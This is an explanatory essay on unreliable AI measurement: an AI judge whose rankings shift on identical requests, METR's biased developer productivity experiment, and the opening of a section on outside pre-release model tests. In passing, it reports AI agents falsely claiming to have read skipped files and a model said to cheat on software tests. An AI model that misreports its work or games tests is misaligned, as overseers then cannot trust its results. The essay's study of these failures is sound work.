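Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, describe a project that stopped before it reached its main question. They wanted to know whether one language model can tell how well another model's worked solution is going after seeing only the first part of it. They first checked whether the observing model gave the same reading twice. It did not, so they never tested the original question and instead published a paper about the unreliable observer.

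An AI judge is a model that grades or ranks the output of other models. Researchers now use judges to select training data, score answers and rank models on leaderboards. If a judge ranks the same answers differently on a second reading, researchers cannot tell whether a change in rankings comes from the answers or the judge.

### The judge, the gates and the log

Zhu and Zhang made two attempts. In the first, GPT-4o mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge was Qwen3.7-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It saw a problem and the opening part of one solution, and answered A or B, with one letter standing for "correct". Zhu and Zhang read the probabilities that the model assigned to the two letters, which show finer differences than the letter alone, and calculated the score

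r = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(incorrect)].

Sorting a problem's four solutions by this score gives the judge's ranking. In the second attempt, the judge received ten candidates at once and ranked all of them.

Each attempt had to pass a validity gate before the main study could go ahead. The first gate had five requirements.

| Requirement | Threshold | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Both letters readable in the reply | at least 0.995 | 1.000 |
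| Complete pairs of readings | at least 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Total probability on the two letters (median) | at least 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Change in a score on repetition (median) | at most 0.03 | 0.007 |
| Rank correlation on repetition (median) | at least 0.90 | 0.400 |

The gate for the second attempt had a single threshold. If the team resent 100 identical requests at least a day later, at least 99 had to return exactly the same ranking.

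The software recorded every request in an append-only log, a file that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It wrote one entry before each request and one after. Together, the entries contained the exact text sent, the raw reply, the time, the number of retries and whatever the provider disclosed about the model. A separate counter went up before each request was sent, so a failed attempt that left no record still counted towards the total. An interrupted run could resume only if its log exactly matched the beginning of the frozen plan.

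### Two clean runs that failed

The first decisive run made all 3,312 planned calls with no retries, transport errors or refusals. To test repeatability, the team repeated a tenth of the readings, which gave 31 usable groups of four solutions. The median rank correlation between the first and second rankings was 0.400, and the correlation was below the required 0.90 in 29 of the 31 groups.

That threshold was stricter than it looks. With four solutions and no ties, the highest possible correlation below 1 is 0.8, which results from swapping two neighbours. A median of 0.90 therefore requires more than half of the groups to come back in exactly the same order.

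The second decisive run repeated 100 requests after the one-day wait. Hashes confirmed that all 100 matched the originals byte for byte, and the model details disclosed by the provider had not changed. The judge returned the same ranking for 78 of the 100 requests, an agreement of 0.78, which was below the required 0.99.

Across both attempts, the project logged 52,988 requests, of which 52,574 (99.2 percent) received a response. Zhu and Zhang warn that this total is not the sample size. It includes development work and failed windows, and some responses were rejections. In one early window, the provider rejected all 1,817 requests. The nearly perfect record of delivery and formatting comes from the two decisive runs, which together made 3,412 calls.

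The study's first conclusion is that complete data, valid formats and matching hashes are not evidence of a reliable measurement. A team that reports them can easily give the impression that someone has checked the measurement itself. The order of the checks also matters. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of how models turn written theories into code, evaluates validity before it looks for an effect, because a corrupted run can produce numbers that look like a null result.

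### Label bias

The first cause had already spoiled an earlier version of the probability test, in which Zhu and Zhang compared readings where A meant "correct" with readings where B did. Swapping the meanings tended to reverse the ranking, with a median correlation of −0.632. The judge had used the two letters almost equally often (734 and 760 times), so counting them would not have revealed the problem.

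The judge's bias toward one letter varied between solutions, so it could change their ranking. An equal bias would have been harmless because it would have moved all the scores together. Suppose the judge would score two solutions 1.0 and 0.8 on a log-odds scale without the bias, and its bias toward the letter A is −0.3 for the first and +0.3 for the second. If A means "correct", the bias is added, the scores become 0.7 and 1.1, and the second solution ranks higher. If B means "correct", the bias is subtracted, the scores become 1.3 and 0.5, and the first solution ranks higher.

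Averaging the two readings recovers 1.0 and 0.8. Zhu and Zhang used this method in the decisive run of the first attempt, asking every question twice with the meanings swapped. The judge still showed label bias in that run, but averaging largely removed it from the scores, so it does not explain the correlation of 0.400.

### Differences too small to resolve

When the judge repeated its scoring in that run, the scores barely changed but the rankings changed substantially, because rankings depend on the differences between scores and most of these were tiny. A typical score changed by 0.0067 when the judge read the same text again. In three quarters of the groups, the two closest solutions were no more than about 0.0005 apart, and the median smallest gap was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Twelve of the 32 groups that the team measured twice contained exact ties.

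Averaging repeated readings would not have helped much. The average of k independent readings has an error √k times smaller than a single reading. To shrink an error of 0.0067 to the size of the median gap, the team would need

(0.0067 / 3 × 10⁻¹⁰)² ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴

readings of each solution. This overstates the difficulty somewhat, since scores close to 0 or 1 usually vary less than scores in the middle, but no realistic budget comes near it. In a simulation by Zhu and Zhang of a related method, which averages many A-or-B answers, increasing the number of answers per reading from 8 to 500 raised the median correlation from 0.33 to 0.57. None of the 3,500 simulated repeats passed the gate. The largest version would have required 748,000 calls.

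The gaps were so small because of the problems the team had chosen. GPT-4o mini solved 78 percent of them, and it produced a mix of correct and incorrect solutions for only 13 of the 80. For the other 67, its four solutions were either all correct or all incorrect, so a sensible judge had little reason to prefer one.

The median correlation also varied with how much of each solution the judge saw. It was 0 at a quarter, 0.77 at half, 0.50 at three quarters and 0 for the whole solution. Zhu and Zhang suggest that the solutions had not yet diverged after a quarter, and that the judge gave equally correct solutions almost the same score once it could see the final answers. This explanation is reasonable, but with only 31 groups spread over the four lengths, the pattern could be partly chance. The pattern also cannot answer the original question, since a judge may rank solutions consistently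 and still be wrong about which is going well.

### Identical requests with different rankings

The 22 rankings that changed in the second attempt were mostly close to the originals. Eleven differed only in the order of one pair of neighbours, and the other 11 differed in the order of 2 to 11 pairs. The changes were spread over 16 of the 25 problems, so one faulty problem could not have caused them all.

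Zhu and Zhang had set the judge's temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, to zero. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable word, but identical requests can still get different replies. A provider handles many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can alter the order in which a chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds after each step, a new order can change the sum slightly, and this is sometimes enough to change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) also lists differences in hardware and in how a model routes requests internally. Neither paper establishes which of these mechanisms is responsible.

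Such small changes have a large effect on whether complete rankings match. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and reversing one pair makes the whole ranking count as different. If each pair kept its order with probability q, independently of the others, the whole ranking would stay the same with probability q⁴⁵. For an agreement of 0.99, q would have to be 0.9998. The judge kept 98.6 percent of pairs in order, which under independence would preserve only about 52 percent of rankings. The actual figure was 78 percent, because the reversals were concentrated in a few rankings.

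### Waiting, changing providers and self-hosting

Zhu and Zhang at first called this problem "overnight drift", which implied that the provider had changed something between the two days. They tested that idea in a preregistered follow-up by sending the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 0.805 between runs on the same day and 0.800 between runs on different days. A second round over five days gave 0.815 and 0.810. Running the requests on different days added no measurable disagreement, so they withdrew the name.

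The second round also showed that same-day agreement can vary a little from day to day. On the least stable of the five days, it fell to 0.780, and nothing the team had recorded beforehand distinguished that day from the others.

In another follow-up, the team sent the requests to models from four providers. In a separate experiment, it ran an open model on its own graphics processor, using software with "batch-invariant" calculations, which are designed to give the same result whatever else the machine is doing.

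| Judge | Median agreement of complete rankings on the same day |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.879 |
| OpenAI | 0.850 |
| Qwen | 0.775 |
| Mistral | 0.740 |
| Own machine, no other work | 0.987 (average) |
| Own machine, eight other streams of requests | 0.893 (average) |

The figures for the team's own machine leave out badly formed replies. Counting these as disagreements lowers agreement to 0.928 on the quiet machine and 0.830 on the busy one. The comparison shows that a heavy load is enough to cause instability as large as that seen at the providers, but whether load was the cause there is unknown because the providers do not disclose how busy their machines are.

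Some providers attach an identifier to each reply to indicate which version of the system produced it, but these identifiers were little help in detecting instability. OpenAI's identifier took 19 values during one day of testing, and replies with the same identifier agreed slightly less often than replies with different ones (0.854 against 0.884). DeepSeek's identifier never changed, but the model's rankings still differed about 12 percent of the time, so checking only that its name and identifier had stayed the same would have missed the instability.

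### The exits the authors did not take

After each failure, Zhu and Zhang had several ways to continue the original study, but they used none of them. They kept all 100 repeated requests in the denominator instead of dropping the 22 changed rankings. They did not lower the threshold, repeat requests until the rankings matched, or collect several rankings after the failure and treat the majority as the judge's true opinion. Their plan included a substitute method, in which the judge states its confidence in words, but it did not list a failed gate as a condition for using that method.

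Changing the metric would have been the easiest to defend. The same 100 replies look very different under three measures of agreement.

| What has to match | Agreement | Threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The complete ranking | 78 of 100 | 0.99 |
| The candidate in first place | 95 of 100 | none |
| The order of each pair | 4,436 of 4,500 (0.986) | none |

Neither of the other two figures reaches 0.99, so changing the metric alone would not have passed the gate. But a threshold of 0.99 for complete rankings has no natural equivalent for first places or pairs, so the team would have had to choose a new one. Thresholds of 0.95 for first places and 0.98 for pairs sound demanding, and the judge would have met both. It would also have met the 0.90 from the first attempt. The project could then have reported, using only correct numbers, that its judge had passed a stability test.

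Such a test would have meant little, because the team would have chosen it knowing that the judge would pass. A much worse judge could also have passed. If 40 of the 100 rankings had changed, with three reversed pairs in each, 97.3 percent of pairs would have kept their order, and a threshold of 0.97 would have looked reasonable.

Medical researchers call this outcome switching. According to *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, the term covers demoting a registered primary outcome and promoting a secondary one. The practice is common even in leading journals. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials from five such journals against their registered plans and found that only 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes were correctly reported. The trial reports also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new. The team wrote to the journals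 about the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

One could object that the complete ranking was the wrong metric from the start. If the original study had needed only the judge's first choice, agreement on first place would have been the right test, and requiring agreement on the complete ranking would have ruled out a usable judge. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* points out more generally that departing from a plan can make a conclusion more valid as well as less. Zhu and Zhang accept part of the objection and recommend choosing a metric that matches what the later study will use.

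A team that discovers such a mistake can register the better metric and collect new data. The follow-up rounds were a partial version of this. In the first one, median agreement on first place was 0.95 within a day and 0.96 between days, and agreement on pairs was again 0.986. So it is fair to say that this judge picked the same winner about 95 percent of the time on these requests. Whether that is stable enough depends on the study using the judge, and Zhu and Zhang had set no requirement for agreement on first place.

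### Changing the question after the instrument failed

Zhu and Zhang published a paper on a different question from the one they had planned to study. Changing the question after seeing the data can be a serious abuse. *HARKing* (1998) coined the term, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and defines it as presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. In *Harking, Sharking, and Tharking* (2017), Hollenbeck and Wright say they think hypothesizing after the results are known is never justified when done secretly, but can help science when done openly.

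Zhu and Zhang openly report the planned gates, both failures and the change in the study's subject. Goldacre and colleagues applied a similar standard to medical trials, counting a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial report declared the change.

The evidence suits the new claim well, though openness alone does not make the claim true. The new paper is about whether the judge gives consistent results, and the failed repeatability test is direct evidence about that, even though it is useless for deciding whether the judge can recognise progress. The new claim therefore doesn't depend on data that the failure made unusable. A team that ran the planned study anyway and added a warning about the judge would have needed readers to believe rankings it had just found to be unstable.

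The follow-ups strengthen the case because Zhu and Zhang wrote down how they would interpret the results before collecting them, and one result contradicted their explanation. They also kept the runs that went wrong. In one, a setting never reached the provider, and all 100 replies were unusable. In another, two copies of the software wrote to the same folder, so some requests had conflicting readings. By their records, they discarded and replaced four windows containing 1,341 of the 9,467 follow-up requests, or 14 percent, and used none of those requests in their results. The recorded causes were technical and unrelated to how stable the rankings were, so there is little reason to suspect that the team was repeating runs to get a preferred answer.

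### Thresholds that no judge could meet

The main weakness of the paper is that the gates may have been impossible to pass. Zhu and Zhang set both thresholds before measuring how much the judge's answers normally varied. The follow-ups put the chance of an identical ranking at about 0.8. If the requests are independent, the chance that at least 99 of 100 agree is

0.8¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹⁹,

or about one in 190 million. With DeepSeek's agreement of 0.879, it is about one in 27,000. Even the open model on a quiet machine, at 0.987, would have failed more than a third of the time.

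A threshold that every available judge fails cannot separate good judges from bad ones, so the judge's failure to reach 0.99 adds almost nothing to its measured agreement of 0.78. The paper is useful mainly as a measurement of how unstable the judge was.

Zhu and Zhang make this criticism themselves. They estimate that a pilot with about 2 percent of the project's calls, or roughly 1,000, would have shown that both thresholds were unreachable. The follow-up that confirmed this for the second gate cost about 3 yuan, less than half a US dollar. They already had software to simulate how often a healthy or a faulty judge would pass, but used it only after the failure. Since waiting a day made no difference, an afternoon of repeated requests would have been enough to show that 0.99 was unreachable.

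Their admission makes the account more trustworthy but doesn't repair the original project. The two attempts cost only about 31 yuan in all, but the team lost the chance to answer its question because it discovered too late that it had given the judge almost indistinguishable solutions and asked for perfect repetition. *PCI Registered Reports*, a service that reviews research plans before the data exist, asks reviewers to consider whether a plan contains enough checks for problems like these, such as evidence that the scores are not all bunched at one end of the scale. It also requires the introduction and hypotheses to stay the same in the final article, so Zhu and Zhang could not have published their new paper as the second stage of the old plan.

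The record has smaller gaps too. Zhu and Zhang froze part of their plan for the second attempt after seeing two development results, so they do not describe that attempt as fully preregistered. Nineteen early runs depended on files that later changed. Nobody can reconstruct exactly what those runs executed, so Zhu and Zhang treat them as exploratory. They publish the derived data and a hash of every file, but release the raw replies only on request.

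Changing the question in this way also affects what others get to read, because teams write papers about their judges mainly when they have trouble with them. If a judge passes its check, the team reports that in a sentence. Someone who read only papers like this one would probably think AI judges are less stable than they are.

### How far the result extends

Studies designed to measure judges in general have found more varied results. Ayyagari, who works at Google, had four judges repeat their verdicts ten times at temperature zero on well-known benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.13 percent of its verdicts on one benchmark, while the least stable judge reversed as many as 9.7 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge, changed about 5 percent of its individual verdicts, but the same group of models topped its leaderboard in all ten repetitions. Two versions of Claude Sonnet reshuffled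 their top three or top five models in about half of the comparisons between repetitions.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave its judge a simpler task. Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether an agent that had skipped some files admitted this, left it out or falsely claimed to have read everything. The researchers submitted each of 774 cases to the judge eight times. All eight verdicts were the same in 705 cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time. Resampling the verdicts changed each of the main rates by less than one percentage point.

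These figures are compatible with those of Zhu and Zhang, whose judge reversed 1.4 percent of pairs. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ, but it suggests that their judge was not unusually erratic. A choice between three categories leaves much less room for small changes than an exact ranking of ten. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of repeated verdicts, observes that judges often name a winner even when their own scores show little difference between the answers. The 80 arithmetic problems created this situation on a large scale. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that tests how judges react to rewording, recommends comparing any effect of rewording with how often the judge agrees with itself when the wording is unchanged. Without that baseline, a researcher could mistake ordinary variation for a reaction to the new words.

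Zhu and Zhang set similar limits on their findings. Their evidence on label bias and on tiny differences comes from one judge, one provider, one language and one kind of problem. Their evidence on repeated requests covers four providers, but only one set of 100 requests, sent on a few days in August 2026. They chose models of different strength, and none of the comparisons shows which judges best. They do not claim that AI judges are useless or that every ranking study would fail as theirs did, since a judge comparing clearly different answers might not have the same problems.

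In a last follow-up, Zhu and Zhang gave the judge clearer differences to find by inserting errors of known type and size into solutions to 25 of the arithmetic problems. They then asked it to rank one correct candidate against nine wrong ones. The judge placed the correct candidate above a given wrong one about 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its success depended more on the type of error than on the size, and for one type of large error it did worse than guessing, with 12 correct judgements out of 36. So the judge could often recognise a mistake, but a higher rank did not reliably mean a smaller error.

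The original question could therefore still be tested with a different design. The problems would need a mixture of right and wrong solutions, and the team could combine several rankings into one if it fixed the number of rankings and the method of combining them beforehand. In a simulation based on the variation they had measured, Zhu and Zhang found that two combined rankings were identical 94 percent of the time when each drew on three calls, 98 percent with five and 99.9 percent with nine. Nine calls per ranking would have met the 0.99 threshold, at a cost of a few yuan. This would have shown only that the judge's rankings were consistent, and the team would still have to compare them with whether the solutions were right.

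## METR's second developer productivity experiment

Before they began their main study, Zhu and Zhang found that their instrument was unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, discovered a similar problem only after collecting data on more than 800 programming tasks. It published its estimates anyway, along with the reasons for distrusting them.

METR's first study of how much time AI tools save experienced programmers covers the tools of February to June 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers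 expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer AI tools affected productivity differently. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. They worked in 143 code repositories. As before, they described each task in advance, submitted it for random assignment and recorded how long it took. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data gave "an unreliable signal" of AI tools' effect on productivity.

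### Tasks and people missing from the experiment

Random assignment makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but only among the tasks that developers submit. During 2025, many developers started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and some no longer wanted to do half their work without them. According to METR (2026), 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

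Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 10 percent of the time on 60 of them and 60 percent on the other 40. The true average saving is

(60 × 10 + 40 × 60) / 100 = 30 percent.

If the developer withholds half of the second group, 80 tasks remain. On average, the draw allows AI on 30 tasks from the first group and 10 from the second. These take an average of (30 × 9 + 10 × 4) / 40, or 7.75 hours each, compared with 10 hours for the tasks without AI. The estimated saving is therefore 22.5 percent. This is too low even though the draw worked perfectly, and adding more tasks chosen in the same way would not bring the estimate closer to 30 percent.

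Better tools can lower the estimate. If the saving on the second group rises to 80 percent and the developer responds by withholding three quarters of that group's tasks, the true average saving rises to 38 percent while the measured average falls to 20 percent. METR expects this selection effect to get worse as models improve.

This bias makes AI look less helpful than it is if developers hold back the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR knows only how much they expected AI to help, and in 2025 such expectations were wrong by about 40 percentage points. But developers who are too optimistic about every task may still know which ones suit AI best, and that is enough to produce the bias.

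Because METR doesn't know how many tasks its developers withheld, it can't calculate bounds the way a team that loses a known number of exam answers can. The 30 to 50 percent figure is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, so the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller.

Some developers refused to take part. If they gain the most from AI, the estimate again understates how much time AI saves developers in general, though not how much it saves the 57 who took part. METR believes that selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the developers who refused probably include the heaviest users of AI.

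METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A developer who values an hour at $100 might have a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If the task is randomly assigned to be done without AI, the 18 extra hours leave the developer $900 better off at the old rate and $900 worse off at the new one. Lower pay therefore gives developers the strongest reason to withhold the tasks on which AI saves the most time, which lowers the estimated speedup. It may also have changed who signed up, with an unclear effect on the estimate, because people who accept $50 an hour could gain either more or less from AI than those who don't. Since the pay and the tools changed together, a simple comparison with the 2025 result can't separate their effects.

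### Problems after the random draw

METR judged the remaining problems less severe, but some of them can still make the two groups of tasks differ, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This probably made the measured time saving smaller than the true one. Suppose that, without AI, five tasks take 2 hours each and five take 10, an average of 6 hours, and that AI halves every time, bringing the average to 3. The true saving is 50 percent. If developers give up on three of the long tasks without AI, the average for the seven they finish is only 4.3 hours, and the saving appears to be 30 percent.

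The actual error is probably smaller, because METR seems to have adjusted for how long developers expected each task to take without AI. This adjustment accounts for dropped tasks that developers expected to be long, but not for those that turned out to be unexpectedly hard. The bias would run the other way if developers dropped tasks that were going quickly, though this seems less likely.

Agents also made it hard to record time, because developers often worked on something else while they waited. Suppose a task would take 45 minutes by hand. With AI, the developer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the agent runs for an hour in between. Recording all 75 minutes would make the task appear to take 67 percent longer with AI, while recording only the 15 minutes would make it appear to take 67 percent less time. The direction of this bias is unclear without knowing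 which habit was more common.

Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in the amount of documentation or the number of tests. Writing extra tests with AI would hide time savings, while careless work with AI would exaggerate them.

Finally, some developers chose different kinds of task because they had agents. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes, which take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer writes eight of them in the same four hours. With AI, the engineer's original workload would take 6 hours instead of 8, a speedup of 33 percent. The new workload takes 8 hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a speedup of 50 percent. Under the note's assumptions, the gain in value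 lies between the two figures. If AI instead makes code changes five times as fast, the figures are 67 and 200 percent.

Developers chose the experiment's tasks knowing that AI might be forbidden, so the tasks fell somewhere between purely old and purely new. Even a perfectly measured time saving could therefore be higher or lower than the gain in value.

### The estimates

METR published a separate estimate for each group of developers. In the table, a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

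| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study (16 people) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. If these are the usual 95 percent intervals, the gap between the two groups is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives a combined time saving of about 6 percent, with an interval from roughly 16 percent less time to 5 percent more.

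Developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools in the first study, while the returning developers took 18 percent less time with them in the second. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors if the two studies were independent. This is some evidence that AI tools had become more helpful, but the second figure leaves out six of the original developers, and the pay and the choice of tasks had also changed.

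Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase and says the central estimate is probably "a bad proxy" for the real effect. It also released the data set.

Bowley (2026) writes in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR could not complete the experiment. But the run was closer to void than incomplete, because METR had plenty of finished tasks and the way developers selected them made the result unreliable.

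### An 18 percent boost and a 19 percent slowdown

Bowley was responding to posts that presented the update as new research showing an 18 percent productivity boost. Those posts used an estimate that covered only 10 of the 57 developers, left out its interval, which includes a 9 percent slowdown, and ignored METR's main message. They also slightly miscalculated, since someone who needs 18 percent less time can do 22 percent more work in an hour.

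Moon (2026), in *METR's February 2026 Update*, made the opposite mistake and reported that the update had confirmed the 19 percent slowdown. That figure comes from the 2025 study, and both new estimates are of a speedup. Moon also describes a comparison with "matched developers without AI access", but in METR's design the same developers worked both with and without AI.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the experiment less carefully than the original post did. It states that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, then warns that the method is unreliable. However, the original post had attributed the belief in a speed-up mainly to conversations, and neither interval excludes a slowdown.

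*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis of the released data, looked for differences between tasks. It found an overall time saving of 6 percent, the same as the combined figure calculated above. The saving was 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5 percent on the others. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25 percent.

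If the difference between 12 and 5 percent is real, developers can tell to some extent which tasks suit AI, and withholding those tasks would bias the result in the way METR suspects. But TFD tried several cut-offs, favoured one that produced a large difference and did not calculate the uncertainty. The evidence for the direction of the bias is therefore weak, though it agrees with what the developers told METR.

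TFD also gives a rough estimate of 20 percent for the saving with the missing work included. This assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing half resembles those with the largest savings in the data. TFD uses these assumptions to produce a high figure and does not present it as a best guess.

The average saving depends heavily on the share of tasks that are missing. If a fifth of all tasks were missing and AI cut the time for them to zero, the average saving would rise from 6 percent to about 25 percent (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 100). If half were missing, a true average of 30 percent would require AI to save 54 percent on the missing tasks, which is plausible for agents. Both calculations weight every task equally, so if developers mostly withheld long tasks, AI could save a larger share of total working time.

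### Whether to publish a number known to be biased

METR could have announced that the experiment had failed without publishing the estimates. The misleading posts are the best argument for doing so, because some readers who saw the "18 percent boost" would have been better informed if they had seen nothing. A percentage is easier to repeat than an explanation of selection effects, and METR did not believe that its percentages measured the real effect.

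If METR had not published the estimates, however, its latest published measurement would still have been the 19 percent slowdown, which came from tools that developers had since replaced. Readers might also have wondered whether METR had dropped a study because it contradicted the first one. METR published the results and the data, so readers could see what it was setting aside and judge its reasons.

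A biased estimate can still be useful if the direction of the bias is known. If selection only hides savings, each interval's limit on how much AI slows developers still holds. For the new developers, tasks probably take at most about 9 percent longer with AI, which is evidence against a continuing slowdown of 19 percent. The true saving, however, could be far larger than the interval's limit of 15 percent. METR calls its estimate a likely "lower-bound" on the true effect, but the estimate is also uncertain, so it does not establish that AI saves at least 4 percent, let alone 18. Even the 9 percent limit is tentative, because the errors in recording time could run in either direction.

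METR would have achieved little by releasing the data without any estimate, because TFD published an overall figure within three weeks, and others could have done the same without repeating METR's warnings.

Publishing was the better choice, but METR could have made the result harder to misquote. Its post gives the smaller group's figure first, calls it a "speedup of -18%" and has no combined estimate in the text. An 18 percent headline would have been less likely if the text had included the 6 percent saving for all submitted tasks, its interval and the reason the true figure is probably higher.

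### The redesign and later results

METR listed several ways to continue. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, which would give them much less reason to withhold particular tasks. But even more people might then refuse to take part, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect, because it would compare dozens of developers instead of hundreds of tasks. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop developers from choosing which tasks to include, but METR would no longer be studying work they had chosen themselves. METR also planned to use questionnaires, records of real work and tests of agents working alone.

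METR had already tried to estimate time savings from transcripts of work with coding agents. Its *Notas de investigación*, an index of its shorter research notes, lists Amy Deng's analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR technical staff. In the note itself, METR (2026) treats the result as a soft upper limit on the true gain, partly because people use agents for tasks they would otherwise not have done. The bias in the transcripts is therefore nearly the opposite of the bias in the experiment, which lost many of the tasks best suited to AI.

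Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed the value and speed of their work. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the wording, and 3 times the speed. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and the results are too high if enthusiasts were more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 study, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

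The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first experiment was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be true, because the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time. But the developers in the first experiment had believed that AI was saving them time, so the survey answers are weak evidence for the size of the gain.

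METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

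The pilot's design avoids several of the problems that spoiled the second experiment. Participants never had to work without AI and could not withhold tasks, and METR counted only the hours a person was actively working, not time spent waiting for an agent. However, the pilot compares two models on a single task and cannot show how much time either saves compared with no AI. METR published it as a preliminary research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

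Earlier that month, METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This figure measures the whole company's progress, which also depends on computing power and other factors, so it doesn't show how much time AI saves one developer. Employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

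Outsiders can check much less of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than of the failed February experiment, for which anyone can download the data and recalculate the estimates. The assessment reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

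## GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6: outside tests without a usable result

AI companies sometimes let outside organisations test a model before its release, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the company's own tests alone. In 2026, two of these tests gave no usable result, and the companies released both models. METR tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different figures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, started work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but decided not to give an assessment.

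### How METR fits a time horizon

In June 2026, METR (2026) set out to measure Sol's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. On this curve, the chance p that the model completes a task that takes people t hours is

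p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the horizon and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds four times out of five, is h / 4^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes both from METR's data file. These figures imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts that the model completes 81 percent of one-hour tasks, 40 percent of 24-hour tasks and 22 percent of 100-hour tasks. On a curve this shallow, a moderate change in success on the longest tasks changes the horizon a lot.

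METR's test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those 31, relying on estimates for the rest. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR labels any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

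The human times also have a missing-data problem, because METR leaves out people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for these attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

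*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the shape of the curve. In data on 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Three horizons from one set of runs

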